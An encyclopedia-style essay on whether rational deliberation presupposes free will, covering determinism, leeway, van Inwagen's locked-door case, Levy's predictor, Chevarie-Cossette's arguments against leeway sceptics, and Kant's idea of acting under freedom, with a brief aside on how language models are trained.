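# Whether Rational Decision-Making Presupposes Free Will, and How Choosing Between Reasons Makes an Agent

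## Free will, reasons and deliberation

Free will is a kind of control that people seem to have over their choices and actions. Philosophers since Plato and Aristotle have argued about what this control consists in, whether anyone has it, and whether it could exist in a world where earlier events fix all later ones. Much of the argument concerns blame and punishment, since it seems unfair to punish people for what was not up to them. Free will also matters to deliberation, because a person deciding between two options seems to assume that she could choose either one. If she is wrong about that, her deliberation may be irrational, and the sciences that study rational choice may rest on a mistake. A related dispute is about whether being an agent consists partly in choosing which of several competing reasons to act on.

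Take Ana, a doctor with two job offers. One is at the hospital near her ailing father, who needs help she could give. The other is a research post abroad, in the field she has worked towards for years. She has good reasons to accept each offer, but she cannot take both and has not yet decided.

### Determinism and the positions on free will

"Free will" has more than one sense. Derk Pereboom, in *Free Will*, separates four:

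- the ability either to act or to refrain;
- the ability to act without causes beyond one's control determining what one does;
- reasons-responsiveness, the capacity to recognise reasons and to act differently when the reasons are different;
- the control that a person needs in order to be morally responsible.

Pereboom ties free will to a strong form of responsibility, in which a wrongdoer deserves blame just for having knowingly done wrong, regardless of any good the blame might do. He sets aside the sense of free will as the ability to respond to reasons because almost nobody denies that people have this ability, so it doesn't distinguish the sides in the debate.

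Leeway, the ability and opportunity to do otherwise than one does, matters more to deliberation than responsibility does. A person can have leeway without being responsible. Chevarie-Cossette points out in *Deliberation and the Possibility of Skepticism* that a child can sensibly ask herself what to do while realising that nobody can hold her responsible. Asking this would be much odder if she believed that she had only one option.

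Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens, including every decision. Suppose it is true and Ana takes the hospital post. Then the state of the world long before her birth, together with the laws, guaranteed that she would take it. She has no control over the distant past or the laws. It seems to follow that she has no control over what they jointly guarantee, and so could not have gone abroad. Carl Ginet and Peter van Inwagen developed this reasoning in the 1960s and 1970s, and it is now called the Consequence Argument.

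Libertarians (the term is unrelated to the political view) hold that determinism would rule out free will, that people have free will, and that determinism is therefore false. Compatibilists hold that free will can exist even if determinism is true. Free will sceptics hold that nobody has free will of the kind in dispute. Hard determinists, an older sort of sceptic, reached that conclusion by asserting determinism. Pereboom reports that most sceptics today don't assert it, because they doubt that anyone is in a position to know whether the universe is deterministic. They think free will of the disputed kind is very unlikely or impossible whether or not determinism is true.

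Their caution is reasonable, because quantum mechanics has not refuted determinism. Rival interpretations fit the theory's success, and some of them are deterministic. In David Bohm's interpretation, hidden facts about particles make the universe deterministic. Hugh Everett's many-worlds theory is also deterministic, though events look random to an observer confined to one world. In the theory of Ghirardi, Rimini and Weber, particles jump at random, so the universe is truly indeterministic. Pereboom adds that even if that theory is right, the randomness might almost vanish at the level of nerve cells. If each of a person's actions were 99.9 per cent probable given what came before, determinism would be false, but hardly anything would have changed for someone in Ana's position.

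Compatibilists have to say where the Consequence Argument goes wrong, or why it does not matter. On their traditional account of ability, a person can do otherwise if she would do otherwise were she to choose to. Ana passes that test in a deterministic world, because she would have taken up the research post had she chosen it. But the test is too easy to pass. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002) describes Luke, whose fear of open spaces makes him unable even to choose to go outside. He passes the test because he would go out if he chose to, yet he plainly cannot go out.

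David Lewis proposed another response in 1981. He agreed that nobody can do something that is or causes a violation of a law of nature. But perhaps Ana can do something such that, if she did it, some law would have been broken, though not by her. Lewis saw nothing incredible in this much weaker power, but van Inwagen did. A harder problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also raises, is that Lewis still needs an account of ability on which Luke lacks it and an ordinary person in a deterministic world has it. Compatibilists of this traditional kind must deny either that the past is fixed or that the laws are, and *No Easy Compatibilism* notes that both denials have theoretical drawbacks.

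Other compatibilists concede the point about leeway but deny that responsibility requires it. They appeal to a kind of example that Harry Frankfurt introduced in 1969. A surgeon has secretly put a device in Jones's brain that will make him vote for one candidate if he shows any inclination to vote for the other. Jones votes for the surgeon's candidate on his own, and the device never activates. He could not have decided otherwise, yet he seems responsible for his vote. Philosophers still dispute whether the example works. Even if it does, it does not resolve the question about deliberation, because someone who believed that a device had closed off one of her options would find it harder to deliberate about that option.

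### Reasons, decisions and predictions

A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action. Ana's father needs help, which is a normative reason for her to take the hospital post. A motivating reason is the consideration an agent actually acts on. The same consideration can be both, but need not be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a finance minister who brings in a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which counts in its favour. A corrupt minister might bring in the same tax because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. That is her motivating reason, but it does not count in favour of the tax.

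A motivating reason can be false. Othello kills Desdemona for her infidelity, although she has been faithful. His belief that she was unfaithful explains the killing, so the entry adds explanatory reasons as a further kind.

Normative reasons can compete. Someone may have a reason to tell a joke because it is funny and a reason not to because it will embarrass someone else. If one reason outweighs the other, it settles what the speaker ought to do. If neither defeats the other, she may tell the joke, but it is not true that she ought to. Ana may likewise have good reasons on both sides that don't settle what she ought to do.

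A person can also have two reasons for the same action and act on only one of them. Someone might see two reasons to vacuum early in the morning: she will have no time later, and the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour. She might act only on the first. Donald Davidson made such cases central to his argument that motivating reasons are causes. He argued that something has to make it true that she acted on one reason and not the other. If Ana goes home, her friends may similarly wonder whether she went for her father's sake or because she was afraid of failing abroad.

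Practical deliberation is reasoning about what to do and aims at a decision, while theoretical deliberation is reasoning about what is true and ends in a belief. The two depend on each other. Ana needs to know how ill her father is before she can sensibly decide, and to find out, she has to decide which doctors to ask. Chevarie-Cossette illustrates the difference with an exam, where working out the right answer is theoretical and deciding whether to write it down is practical. As in Pećnjak and Anić's usage, "deliberation" here means the whole process of weighing options that ends in a choice, not just the final choice.

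A decision differs from a prediction, though both concern the future and Ana might express either by saying "I'll go home". Her sister can predict that Ana will go home, on the evidence that she always has when the family needed her. Ana can find the same evidence convincing, but if she has not yet decided, she still has to make up her mind. If she decides to go home but ends up abroad, her sister's prediction was false, whereas Ana's decision was not false but abandoned or not carried out. *Practical Reason* (Wallace and Kiesewetter 2024) illustrates the difference with a shopping trip. Someone who intends to shop on Wednesday does not drop the intention on noticing that she has not yet shopped, but goes shopping when Wednesday comes.

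Deciding also differs from judging what one ought to do. A person can read a mystery novel for another hour while judging that she should get back to work. Philosophers disagree about whether reasoning ends with the judgement or also includes forming an intention. On the narrower view, Ana has finished reasoning once she has worked out what she ought to do, though she still has to decide what she will do. Wallace and Kiesewetter think all sides should accept the weaker claim that practical reason includes some capacity to change one's intentions. The gap between judging and deciding is especially wide if Ana's reasons favour neither post, because she could finish judging and still have to choose between the posts.

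### Three claims about open options

Deliberators do not consider just anything. Chevarie-Cossette gives the case of someone in Europe who wants to reach Australia next week. Flying a military jet might be the best way to get there, but for an ordinary traveller to weigh it seriously would be daydreaming. People restrict their deliberation to what they take to be available. From this modest observation it is a short step to a larger one about free will, and writers on the subject often take it without saying which of these claims they mean:

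- The belief claim: a rational deliberator must believe that her options are open.
- The openness claim: rational decision requires that the options really are open.
- The theory claim: the theory of rational choice has to assume that they are open.

The belief claim has the widest support. *Closing the door on the belief in ability thesis* repeats Dana Nelkin's remark that participants in the free will debate, who rarely agree, do agree that rational deliberation presupposes a belief in freedom. In *Deliberation and the Presumption of Open Alternatives*, Tomis Kapitan says it seems undeniable that a deliberator presumes she is free to take any of several alternatives, and he connects this with Kant's idea that practical reason must regard itself as free.

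This agreement is limited, because "open" can mean two things. Richard Taylor and Ginet thought that a deliberator is committed to libertarian free will. Daniel Dennett and Kapitan thought that she needs only epistemic openness. An option is epistemically open when nothing the deliberator knows or is certain of rules it out. Ana does not know which post she will take, so both are epistemically open to her even if the laws of nature determined her choice long ago. A determinist contradicts herself whenever she deliberates on the stronger reading, but not on the weaker one. Chevarie-Cossette also prefers to say that deliberators must *presume* that their options are open, which they might do without quite believing it.

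None of this yet supports the openness claim. Suppose the research institute withdrew Ana's offer this morning, but the letter has not arrived. One of her options is closed, yet she is deliberating as rationally as she was yesterday. A defender of the openness claim can reply that only something like Ana's decision to accept the job must be open, and the withdrawal does not affect that. This reply is fair, but it needs its own argument, and the fact that Ana cannot help regarding the decision as open is not one. If deliberators seem free to themselves because they do not yet know what they will do, they will seem free whether or not they are. *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom* counts this as a strength of such explanations. If people are not free, the explanations show why they mistakenly seem so, and if people are free, the same ideas can be used in a compatibilist account of their freedom.

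The theory claim concerns decision theory, the formal study of rational choice used by economists and others. A decision theorist draws Ana's situation as a tree with two branches and asks which branch is rational for her. List (2024), in *Decision theory presupposes free will*, argues that this question makes sense only if both branches are possible. He uses "free will" in a demanding sense that includes real alternatives. The economist Itzhak Gilboa, whom List quotes, thinks that free will is an illusion, but one "essential to rational decision making". Gilboa therefore accepts something close to the belief claim but rejects the openness claim, a position that may be mistaken but is not obviously incoherent.

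The theory claim could also be true while the openness claim is false. Economists often make assumptions they know are false, such as that buyers are perfectly informed, and their models remain useful. List needs a further principle to get from what a theory assumes to what is true, namely that scientists have good reason to believe in whatever their best explanations require.

### Choosing between reasons and being an agent

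All three claims are about options. What Ana does with her reasons, and whether doing it is part of what makes her an agent, are separate questions.

On one familiar view, reasons are like weights on a scale, and Ana's decision depends on whether her father or her research weighs more. Many incompatibilists reject this view. According to the earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will*, they hold that a free agent can act on any of several motives that make different actions attractive, without a further consideration to tip the balance. If they are right, Ana has to do more than weigh her reasons. She also has to settle which of them she will act on.

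Whether agency requires choosing between reasons depends partly on what "agent" means. List calls something an intentional agent if it interacts with its surroundings in an intelligible, goal-directed way. A cat stalking a bird seems to qualify, though it is doubtful that the cat chooses between reasons. On a richer notion, an agent is something that can face considerations on both sides and decide which will count. A person's view of determinism does not settle which notion they should accept. A compatibilist could say that Ana makes herself the agent she is by choosing between her reasons, even though her character and history fix how she chooses. A libertarian could say that her choice was undetermined and still deny that choosing between reasons is what makes her an agent.

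The same questions arise for artificial systems. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2024) proposes asking whether explaining a system's behavior requires treating it as an intentional agent that can choose between alternatives and control what it does. Experiments have focused on language models, the kind of program behind chatbots. Developers first train a large network of adjustable numbers to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing, shifting the numbers after each attempt to make the right fragment likelier. They then train it further on examples of good answers and with rewards, which strengthen whatever tendencies produced the outputs that human raters or automatic checks scored highly. To answer a question, the finished model computes a probability for each possible next fragment, the software picks one, often partly at random, and the process repeats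 until the answer is complete.

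## Thought experiments about what a deliberator must believe

Philosophers have mostly tested the belief claim by describing someone with odd beliefs and asking whether she could still deliberate. Much of the debate goes back to a case that Peter van Inwagen published in 1983, which Caruso (2020) quotes in *On the Compatibility of Rational Deliberation and Determinism*. A man in a room with two doors believes that one is unlocked and the other is locked and impassable, but he has no idea which is which. Van Inwagen asks readers to imagine the man deliberating about which door to leave by.

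It is hard to imagine the man deliberating about which door to leave by without imagining him confused. As Dana Nelkin points out, he can deliberate about related questions, such as which door to try or which handle to jiggle. But suppose one door leads to a garden and the other to a car park, and he weighs the flowers against the convenience. Only one door will let him out, and his conclusion won't affect which one.

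In *Sceptical Deliberations*, Chevarie-Cossette (2020) reports that almost everyone who has discussed cases like this finds the deliberation irrational, including people who disagree about free will. Karen Nielsen is the only exception he lists.

The case matters because a determinist can seem to face the same problem in every decision. Suppose Ana is choosing between two jobs and believes that determinism makes it impossible for her to take one of them, though she does not know which. That job is like the locked door. If the man cannot rationally deliberate about which door to choose, it seems she cannot rationally deliberate about which job to take, or about anything else. Pereboom, who thinks determinists can deliberate rationally, accepts that he has to explain how Ana differs from the man.

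### The case for a belief in open options

Van Inwagen's own explanation is that someone who deliberates about whether to do one thing or another shows by her behaviour that she believes each is in her power. The man does not believe this of both doors, so he cannot deliberate about them. Van Inwagen concluded that people who reject free will condemn themselves to "a life of perpetual logical inconsistency", because they deliberate all the time.

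Richard Taylor and Carl Ginet had reached similar conclusions in the 1960s by thinking about control, and Kapitan sets out their arguments in *Deliberation and the Presumption of Open Alternatives*. Taylor held that anyone deciding what to do must believe the choice is up to her. She could not believe this if she thought conditions outside her control would produce the choice, so she must take it to be undetermined. Ginet held that a deliberator must believe her choice will be effective, and that determinism would make all choices ineffective. A determinist would then either be unable to choose or know she was constantly deluded.

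Kapitan replies that Ginet's argument relies on an ambiguity in the word "effective". In Ginet's examples, a choice is ineffective because it plays no essential part in what the person ends up doing. A determinist can consider her choices effective in this sense, because she can believe that earlier events will cause her choice and that her choice will cause her action. If Ginet insists that only an undetermined choice is effective, a determinist has no reason to grant his opening premise that deliberators must believe their choices are effective.

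Kapitan also finds an ambiguity behind the idea that a deliberating determinist contradicts herself. "Ana does not believe that anything has determined her to go home" might mean that she has no belief on the matter, or that she believes nothing has. To deliberate, Ana plausibly must lack the belief that something has already ensured her return, since otherwise she would have little to decide. A determinist can meet this condition, because she can believe that something has already fixed what she will do without believing that going home is the fixed option, or that going abroad is.

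This clears the determinist of an outright contradiction, but van Inwagen's example of the room is still a problem for her. Like her, the man in the room has no belief about which option is closed to him. He believes only that one of the doors is locked, and that seems to be enough to make his deliberation irrational.

### Ability, openness and efficacy

Philosophers have proposed three main principles to explain what goes wrong in the room. In each, the options are incompatible, and "can" covers both ability and opportunity.

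A person deliberates rationally about whether to do A or B only if she believes she can do A and believes she can do B.

The man in the room lacks one of these beliefs, so the principle accounts for his case. But taken literally, it is too strict. Chevarie-Cossette describes James, who is deciding whether to walk to work by Oxford Street or Divinity Street. James has no firm belief that either street is passable. He assumes that both are in order to plan his walk, which is not irrational. Nielsen gives the example of the climber Aron Ralston, whose hand was trapped under a boulder and who could survive only by cutting it off. Someone in his position might well doubt that he had the courage, but it would be irrational of him not to consider cutting it off.

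Chevarie-Cossette therefore weakens the principle. In his 2020 version, a rational deliberator must not *believe* that one of her options is unavailable, even if she does not know which one. In his later version, she must *presume* that each is available. James satisfies both versions, and the man in the room satisfies neither. All versions of the principle concern what the deliberator thinks, so Ana satisfies them even when the institute has withdrawn her offer but the letter has not yet reached her.

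Rational deliberation among several actions requires **epistemic openness**, which means that for each action, the person is uncertain whether she will do it, and her doing it is consistent with everything settled for her at the time.

This is close to Pereboom's wording, which Caruso adopts and which develops ideas from Daniel Dennett and Kapitan. A proposition is "settled" for someone when she believes it and disregards any doubt she has about it. Pereboom adds an exception for someone who has not noticed an inconsistency. Kapitan's example of Mr Hawkins shows why the exception is useful. At ten in the morning, Hawkins decides to take his son bowling at three. At 2:44, busy with other things, he starts to wonder whether to take his son bowling or play golf at three. He has temporarily forgotten his earlier decision but has not given it up, since he would readily accept his secretary's reminder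 a minute later. Until then, he is deliberating.

A determinist easily satisfies epistemic openness, because she knows far too little about the past and the laws to work out what she will do. But the man in the room satisfies it too, since nothing he knows rules out his leaving by the left-hand door or by the right. So epistemic openness cannot be what he lacks, as Nelkin and Pereboom both concede.

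The principle may also exclude some good deliberation. A chess novice whose teacher has told her to castle may know that she will castle and still want to see why it is a good move before deciding on it. She has not yet chosen, so she differs from Kapitan's hiker, who keeps examining his reasons after choosing the left-hand path. Kapitan says the hiker is no longer deliberating about whether to take it.

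**Deliberative efficacy.** To deliberate rationally about whether to do A or B, a person must believe that under normal conditions, if her deliberation led her to judge A best, she would do A on the basis of that deliberation, and likewise for B.

Derk Pereboom argues that to deliberate rationally, people must believe that they would normally do whatever they judged best. Randolph Clarke and Dana Nelkin propose similar conditions, though Nelkin also argues that deliberators are committed to a richer kind of freedom. A man who knows that one of two doors is locked, but not which, fails Pereboom's test, because if he judged it best to leave by the locked door, he would stay where he was. A determinist can pass it, because a choice can have causes and still cause an action. Chevarie-Cossette suggests that free will sceptics compare this with the extinction of the dinosaurs. Even if the big bang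 had already settled that they would die out, the meteorite was no less effective in killing them.

The phrase "on the basis of that deliberation" is there for cases such as Chevarie-Cossette's eccentric dean, who tells a philosopher that he will offer him a job if the philosopher first deliberates about whether to accept it. Deliberating might well get the philosopher the job. But however useful it is, it would be irrational, because he knows that nobody has made the offer he is deliberating about.

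Deliberation requires more than a belief in efficacy. Kapitan imagines Nadia in an ice cream shop, believing that she would eat chocolate ice cream if she chose it. She also dislikes the taste, expects it to give her a rash, and believes that these facts will cause her not to choose it. Chocolate is therefore not an open option for her, even though choosing it would be effective. For this reason, Kapitan and Pereboom require both epistemic openness and efficacy.

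Chevarie-Cossette's later chapter tests the principles against further cases. In one, he wants to see either *The Fabelmans* or *Blade Runner* and knows that *Blade Runner* is not showing. In another, he knows only that one of the two is not showing, which is parallel to the case of the room with two doors. In a third, a smoker deliberating about whether to stop thinks that she can, but expects her will to fail. In the last, someone has a phobia of anything that reminds her of red blood cells. She knows that she cannot bring herself to decide to eat a red sweet, though she would eat it if she did decide to.

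The table applies the three principles to these people and to an ordinary determinist. For efficacy, it uses Chevarie-Cossette's simpler wording, in which the deliberator must presume that she would do whichever thing she *decided* to do. The verdicts on the smoker and the phobic are his.

| Deliberator | Is her deliberation rational? | Belief in ability | Epistemic openness | Deliberative efficacy |
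|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows that a particular film is not showing | No | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Knows that one of two films is not showing, but not which | No | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Ordinary determinist | In dispute | Passes if she thinks determinism leaves her alternatives; fails if she thinks it leaves only one option | Passes | Passes |
| Smoker who doubts that she will carry out her decision | Yes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
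| Phobic who cannot decide to eat the red sweet | No | Fails | Fails | Passes |

Belief in ability fits these cases best. But the determinist's case cannot count for or against it, since that case is what the dispute is about. Defenders of efficacy also have a possible reply to the smoker case. Kapitan noted that many deliberators are not certain their efforts will succeed, and he allowed them to presume only that success is probable. A weak enough version of this requirement might accommodate the smoker, though it is not obvious how weak it would have to be.

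The phobic poses little difficulty for someone who requires openness as well as efficacy, because she is certain that she will not eat the sweet and so fails the openness condition. Chevarie-Cossette therefore changes the case. Suppose someone knows that a mental block prevents her from deciding on one of two options, but does not know which one. She satisfies both conditions, at least on his wording of efficacy, but he still thinks her deliberation is irrational.

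### Believing in determinism and denying leeway

The determinist's entry for belief in ability has two parts because determinists disagree about whether people have leeway. Suppose Ana and her sister both believe that the past and the laws fix every choice. Ana is a compatibilist about ability and thinks she can still take either post, while her sister thinks determinism leaves everyone with a single option at every moment. Ana can therefore satisfy even the strict belief-in-ability principle, but her sister cannot.

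Chevarie-Cossette complains that much of the literature conflates believing in determinism with believing that one has no alternatives. Pereboom, for instance, assumes that if determinism is true, people evidently lack alternatives. But a person can rationally believe in compatibilism, even if it is false. Galen, the ancient physician, could rationally deliberate about whether to bleed a patient, although he was wrong to think that bleeding might help. So some determinists can deliberate rationally, because they do not think that determinism takes away their options.

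Leeway sceptics, who think that nobody ever has more than one option, raise a harder question. They need not be determinists or sceptics about free will. Some philosophers, often influenced by Frankfurt's examples, deny that people have leeway but hold that they are free and responsible without it. If leeway sceptics cannot deliberate rationally, neither can these philosophers.

Caruso defends the determinist with an argument modelled on G. E. Moore's proof that the external world exists. One morning Caruso deliberated rationally about what to wear. He also believed that causes beyond his control determined his actions. He is surer of both facts than of any philosophical argument against them, and together they entail that a person can deliberate rationally while believing in determinism. He also defends this view against Yishai Cohen's example of a deliberator who thinks that manipulators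 determine whatever she does. Caruso's argument will not persuade anyone who disagrees, because van Inwagen never denied that determinists deliberate. He thought that they were inconsistent when they did, and people with inconsistent beliefs can still deliberate about what to wear.

Kapitan's continuation of Nadia's story bears more directly on leeway. She has ruled out chocolate and has 32 flavours left. An astrologer has convinced her that the stars have determined that she will not choose one particular flavour, though she has no idea which. Taylor and van Inwagen would apparently have to say that she cannot rationally deliberate, since she does not take every flavour to be open. Kapitan finds this unreasonable, because Nadia is hungry, has likes and dislikes, and will get a flavour only by choosing it. He thinks the same holds if she believes that the exact flavour she will choose is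 already determined. He admits that philosophers' intuitions clash here, and suggests that experimental psychology may have to settle the matter.

### Levy's predictor

Van Inwagen wrote that all philosophers who had thought about deliberation agreed that nobody can deliberate about an act without believing it possible. Neil Levy's *Closing the door on the belief in ability thesis* argues that van Inwagen and the many who followed him were wrong to accept this principle. Levy's earlier article, *Determinist deliberations* (2006), argued that the determinist's defenders must show not only that accepting determinism is consistent with deliberating, but also that a person can do both without great psychological strain. He thought that their examples had not shown this.

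Levy offered his own example, which *A Note on Determinism and Deliberation* (Pećnjak and Anić, 2026) quotes. Sally is in a room with two doors. She knows that one is locked and the other unlocked, but not which. She also knows that an alien scientist can predict human decisions with complete accuracy, and that the door he has predicted she will choose is the unlocked one. Levy thinks that Sally can deliberate, because which door she goes through depends on how her deliberation comes out.

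Sally and van Inwagen's man both believe that one of the doors will not open, and neither knows which. If that belief were enough to make his deliberation irrational, it would make hers irrational too. But Sally expects that whichever door she chooses will open, and the man does not. This supports the view that what he lacks is efficacy. *Pereboom's Defense of Deliberation-Compatibilism* (2019) concludes that Pereboom has no satisfactory explanation of how the irrational case differs from the determinist's ordinary deliberation. Levy's example at least suggests what the difference might be.

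Pećnjak and Anić object that Sally has no need to deliberate. She can grab either handle without thinking, since the door she goes for will be the unlocked one. That is true if all she wants is to get out. But if Ana were in the room, with the hospital behind one door and the research institute behind the other, she would be foolish to grab a handle at random. Pećnjak and Anić also argue that if determinism is true, nobody deliberates at all, because an agent must initiate and control deliberation, and the past and the laws of nature would control everything. A compatibilist will reject that account of control. The argument is also about what deliberation is, and it leaves open what a deliberator has to believe.

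A defender of van Inwagen could reply more effectively that Sally *does* believe that she can go through either door, since whichever she chose would turn out to be unlocked. This reply keeps the principle by reading "can" as "would, if she chose to", but a determinist can believe that she can do otherwise in that sense. So unless we say that Sally is as irrational as the man, the belief-in-ability principle is either false or no threat to determinists.

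### Beau and Skye

Chevarie-Cossette thinks that leeway sceptics are in difficulty all the same, and that the difficulty comes from deciding, which is what deliberation aims at. His argument of 2020 has three premises:

1. If a leeway sceptic deliberates rationally about whether to do A or B, she can rationally decide to do A or to do B.
2. If she can rationally decide to do one of them, she does not believe that one of the two is something she cannot do, unless "can" means something like "would, if she decided to".
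3. If "can" does mean that, leeway scepticism is false.

So leeway sceptics can deliberate rationally only if their view is false. The third premise is fairly safe. Chevarie-Cossette wrote his article, and he would have refrained if he had decided to. If that is all it takes to be able to refrain, then he could have done otherwise, but leeway sceptics believe that nobody ever can.

Most of the dispute is about the second premise. He begins by noting that it is odd to decide "I shall swim this afternoon, though I cannot", or to promise help that one believes one cannot give. He explains that people use decisions and promises to plan and to coordinate with one another, and a plan to do what one believes impossible serves neither purpose. He then extends the point to someone who thinks "I cannot do one of these two things, I don't know which, but I shall do this one". Such a plan might not be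 hopeless, but he thinks it is still a poor one.

He allows that the number of options matters. Someone with a hundred options can sensibly choose among them if she knows that one is closed, but not if she knows that only one is open. He thinks a choice between two options, one of them closed, is more like the second case. If he is wrong, he says, the sceptic may still be able to deliberate between two options, but not among larger numbers of them.

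He then compares two people. Beau is deciding whether to see *Isle of Dogs* or *The Square*, although he has learnt that one of them is no longer showing. Skye, a leeway sceptic, is deciding whether to go for a run or a swim. She believes that she can do only one of them, but does not know which. Beau's decision would be irrational, since deciding to see *The Square* gives him no reason to think that the cinema is showing it. Skye seems better off, because once she decides to run, she can predict that she will run and infer that running was the option open to her.

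Chevarie-Cossette grants that Skye is more rational than Beau but objects to the order of events. Skye first decides, then predicts that she will act, then infers that she can. For a short time, she has decided to do something that, as far as she can tell, she may well be unable to do. That time is longer if she doubts herself, for example if she decides to visit her mother in a fortnight but suspects for a week that she will not go. For a leeway sceptic, suspecting that she will not go amounts to suspecting that she cannot, whereas someone who believes in leeway can have the same doubts and still believe that she *can* go.

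The short gap is not very worrying, because Skye, like Sally, can know before she decides that whichever option she settles on will probably turn out to have been the open one. The visit to her mother is a better example, but it fits poorly with Chevarie-Cossette's account of what decisions are for. Suppose that Skye and a believer in leeway each have a 60 per cent chance of visiting as planned. Their plans are equally reliable, and their mothers have equally good reason to expect them. If decisions are irrational when they make bad plans, it is hard to see why Skye's is worse. The quality of her plan seems to depend on how likely she is to do what she decides, and the efficacy principle already covers that.

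Skye does lose the distinction between deciding and predicting that other people can make. Most people can decide to do something while suspecting that they will fail, and can predict what they will do without having decided to do it. According to Chevarie-Cossette, Skye can rationally decide to do something only if she also predicts that she will do it, and once she has predicted it, there may be little point in resisting. He softened this conclusion in a later chapter, where he holds that sceptics can deliberate rationally, but only if they drop their doctrine while they deliberate.

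### Can a repaired efficacy principle help the sceptic?

The sceptic's defence relies heavily on efficacy, but Chevarie-Cossette argues in the later chapter that she is not entitled to rely on it. The problem cases for efficacy are old counterexamples to the traditional compatibilist account of ability, which says that a person can do something if she would do it if she chose to. J. L. Austin described a golfer who misses a short putt and is annoyed because he *could* have holed it. He tried and missed, so being able to do something does not guarantee success. The red sweets example comes from Keith Lehrer. The person with the phobia would eat one if she chose to, but she is unable to, for the same reason that Luke cannot go outside.

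Chevarie-Cossette uses this to pose a dilemma for the sceptic. Suppose the sceptic revises the efficacy principle to handle the golfer case, for example by requiring a deliberator to presume only that she would succeed in several situations much like the actual one. A compatibilist can then make the same revision and say that the golfer *can* hole the putt because he does so in several such situations. If such revisions work, "can" does mean something like "would, if she chose to", so people can often do otherwise and leeway scepticism is false. If no revision works, the sceptic loses the efficacy principle and seems to be left with the principle that deliberators must presume their options are open.

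The sceptic can answer this ingenious dilemma. An account of ability has to give necessary and sufficient conditions for being able to do something, whereas a principle about rational deliberation need only give a necessary condition, which other principles can supplement. The golfer shows that the compatibilist's original condition was not necessary for ability, and the repair fixes this. But even the repaired condition is not sufficient, because the phobic meets it and is still unable to eat the sweet. The sceptic can exclude the phobic by appealing to epistemic openness, since the phobic is certain that she will not eat the sweet. The compatibilist cannot do the same, because what someone is certain of does not settle what she is able to do.

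Chevarie-Cossette's argument therefore depends a good deal on the case of the person with the mental block who does not know which of her options it affects. Even in this case, it matters how efficacy is defined. Pereboom's version is about what she would do if she *judged* an option best, not what she would do if she decided on it. If the block stopped her from deciding on the option she judged best, she would not act on her judgement. She should know this, so she fails Pereboom's test. Skye has no such reason to doubt that she would act on her judgement, because she thinks the past works through her judgements and does not override them.

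Pereboom's wording, however, does not cover cases in which the deliberator judges neither option best, and Ana may well be in that position. Chevarie-Cossette had earlier suggested replacing "judged best" with "chosen" for this reason, but that wording fails to exclude the person with the mental block. Edmund Henden, whom Pećnjak and Anić quote, holds that in such cases a deliberator must assume that her own extra effort to choose makes the difference. He thinks the effort would seem pointless to someone who believed that the outcome depended solely on earlier events. A determinist can answer that the effort is one of the events on which the outcome depends, but she may still need a principle about efficacy that covers choices between options when neither seems better.

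Chevarie-Cossette objects that it is ad hoc for sceptics to use "can" in one sense for deliberation and in another for freedom, since people exercise their freedom above all in deliberating and choosing. He adds that "I am not free to swim this afternoon, but I shall" sounds as odd as the earlier example with "cannot". The oddness is suggestive but not decisive, because "I am not free to swim" ordinarily implies that something would stop the speaker if she tried, and a leeway sceptic does not believe that about everything she fails to do.

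### Other ways out for the sceptic

A sceptic might try to do without decisions. Tony Honoré suggested that people could come to think of making up their minds as becoming aware of an intention. Nielsen, following Aristotle, treats deliberation as a kind of inquiry. If Ana is only trying to find out what she should do, she doesn't have to believe that both answers are open, just as someone doing a sum doesn't. In 2020 Chevarie-Cossette replied that inquiry can end without settling the matter, as when the reasons on both sides can't readily be compared, and the person then has to decide. He no longer finds this convincing, because someone who is still hesitating may be going over the same reasons again or may be indecisive. His later reply is that even someone inquiring into the best means to an end has to leave out means she thinks she cannot use.

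The sceptic might instead admit that her deliberation is irrational but continue because it works. Philosophers have described people who seem right to attempt what they think impossible, such as a lifeguard who tries to revive a swimmer he believes is dead, or a prisoner who resolves to withstand torture although he is convinced he cannot. Chevarie-Cossette suggests that the prisoner really decides to resist for as long as he can. He also suggests that when so much is at stake it may be irrational to regard success as impossible, or that the decision may be useful but still irrational, like deliberating to please the dean. None of this helps a sceptic choosing between a run and a swim. If she says that such irrationality does not matter, he asks why someone who is happier believing in open options should take scepticism seriously.

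Finally, a sceptic about moral responsibility could drop the claim that people lack leeway and hold on other grounds that nobody deserves blame. Chevarie-Cossette's arguments would not apply to her view, since they are about leeway, not blame.

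## Arguments from the deliberator's standpoint to actual freedom

Even if every rational deliberator has to presume that her options are open, they might not be. Some philosophers have nevertheless argued, from the standpoint of someone deciding what to do, that she is free, or at least free in some respect. If they can show that her options really are open, the openness claim is true, and Ana can learn something about the world just by noticing that she has a decision to make.

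Philosophers call arguments of this kind transcendental arguments. They start from something nobody in the debate denies, such as that people have experiences or make decisions. The conclusion is that something more disputed must also be true, because the starting point would be impossible without it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transcendental Arguments* credits Immanuel Kant with being the first to use them systematically.

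Barry Stroud published the best-known objection to transcendental arguments in 1968. His target was P. F. Strawson's argument that objects go on existing when nobody perceives them, which the lecture handout *Transcendental Arguments* sets out. People think of some things they perceive as the same things they perceived earlier. Strawson held that they could think this way only if they had criteria for recognising the same thing again and things commonly met those criteria. Stroud replied that a thing can meet the accepted criteria for being something it is not, as many women met witch-hunters' accepted tests for witches. More generally, a sceptic can say that the thinking in question requires only that people *believe* the disputed claim, whether or not it is true.

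The same objection applies to free will. If deliberating requires Ana to regard herself as free, then her deliberating shows that she regards herself as free, but showing that she is free takes a further step. Kant tried to do without that step, while Dana Nelkin tried to supply it.

### Kant on acting under the idea of freedom

Kant gives his argument in the third part of the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). His main aim there is to show that morality binds every rational being, and his argument requires freedom. He defines the will as a kind of causality that living beings have insofar as they are rational. A will is free if it can act without outside causes determining it, and Kant counts a person's own desires among the outside causes. He thinks a cause that followed no law would be absurd. A free will must therefore follow a law, and since nothing outside it can supply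 that law, it must supply its own. Kant identifies this law with the moral law, which tells people to act only on principles that they could will everyone to follow.

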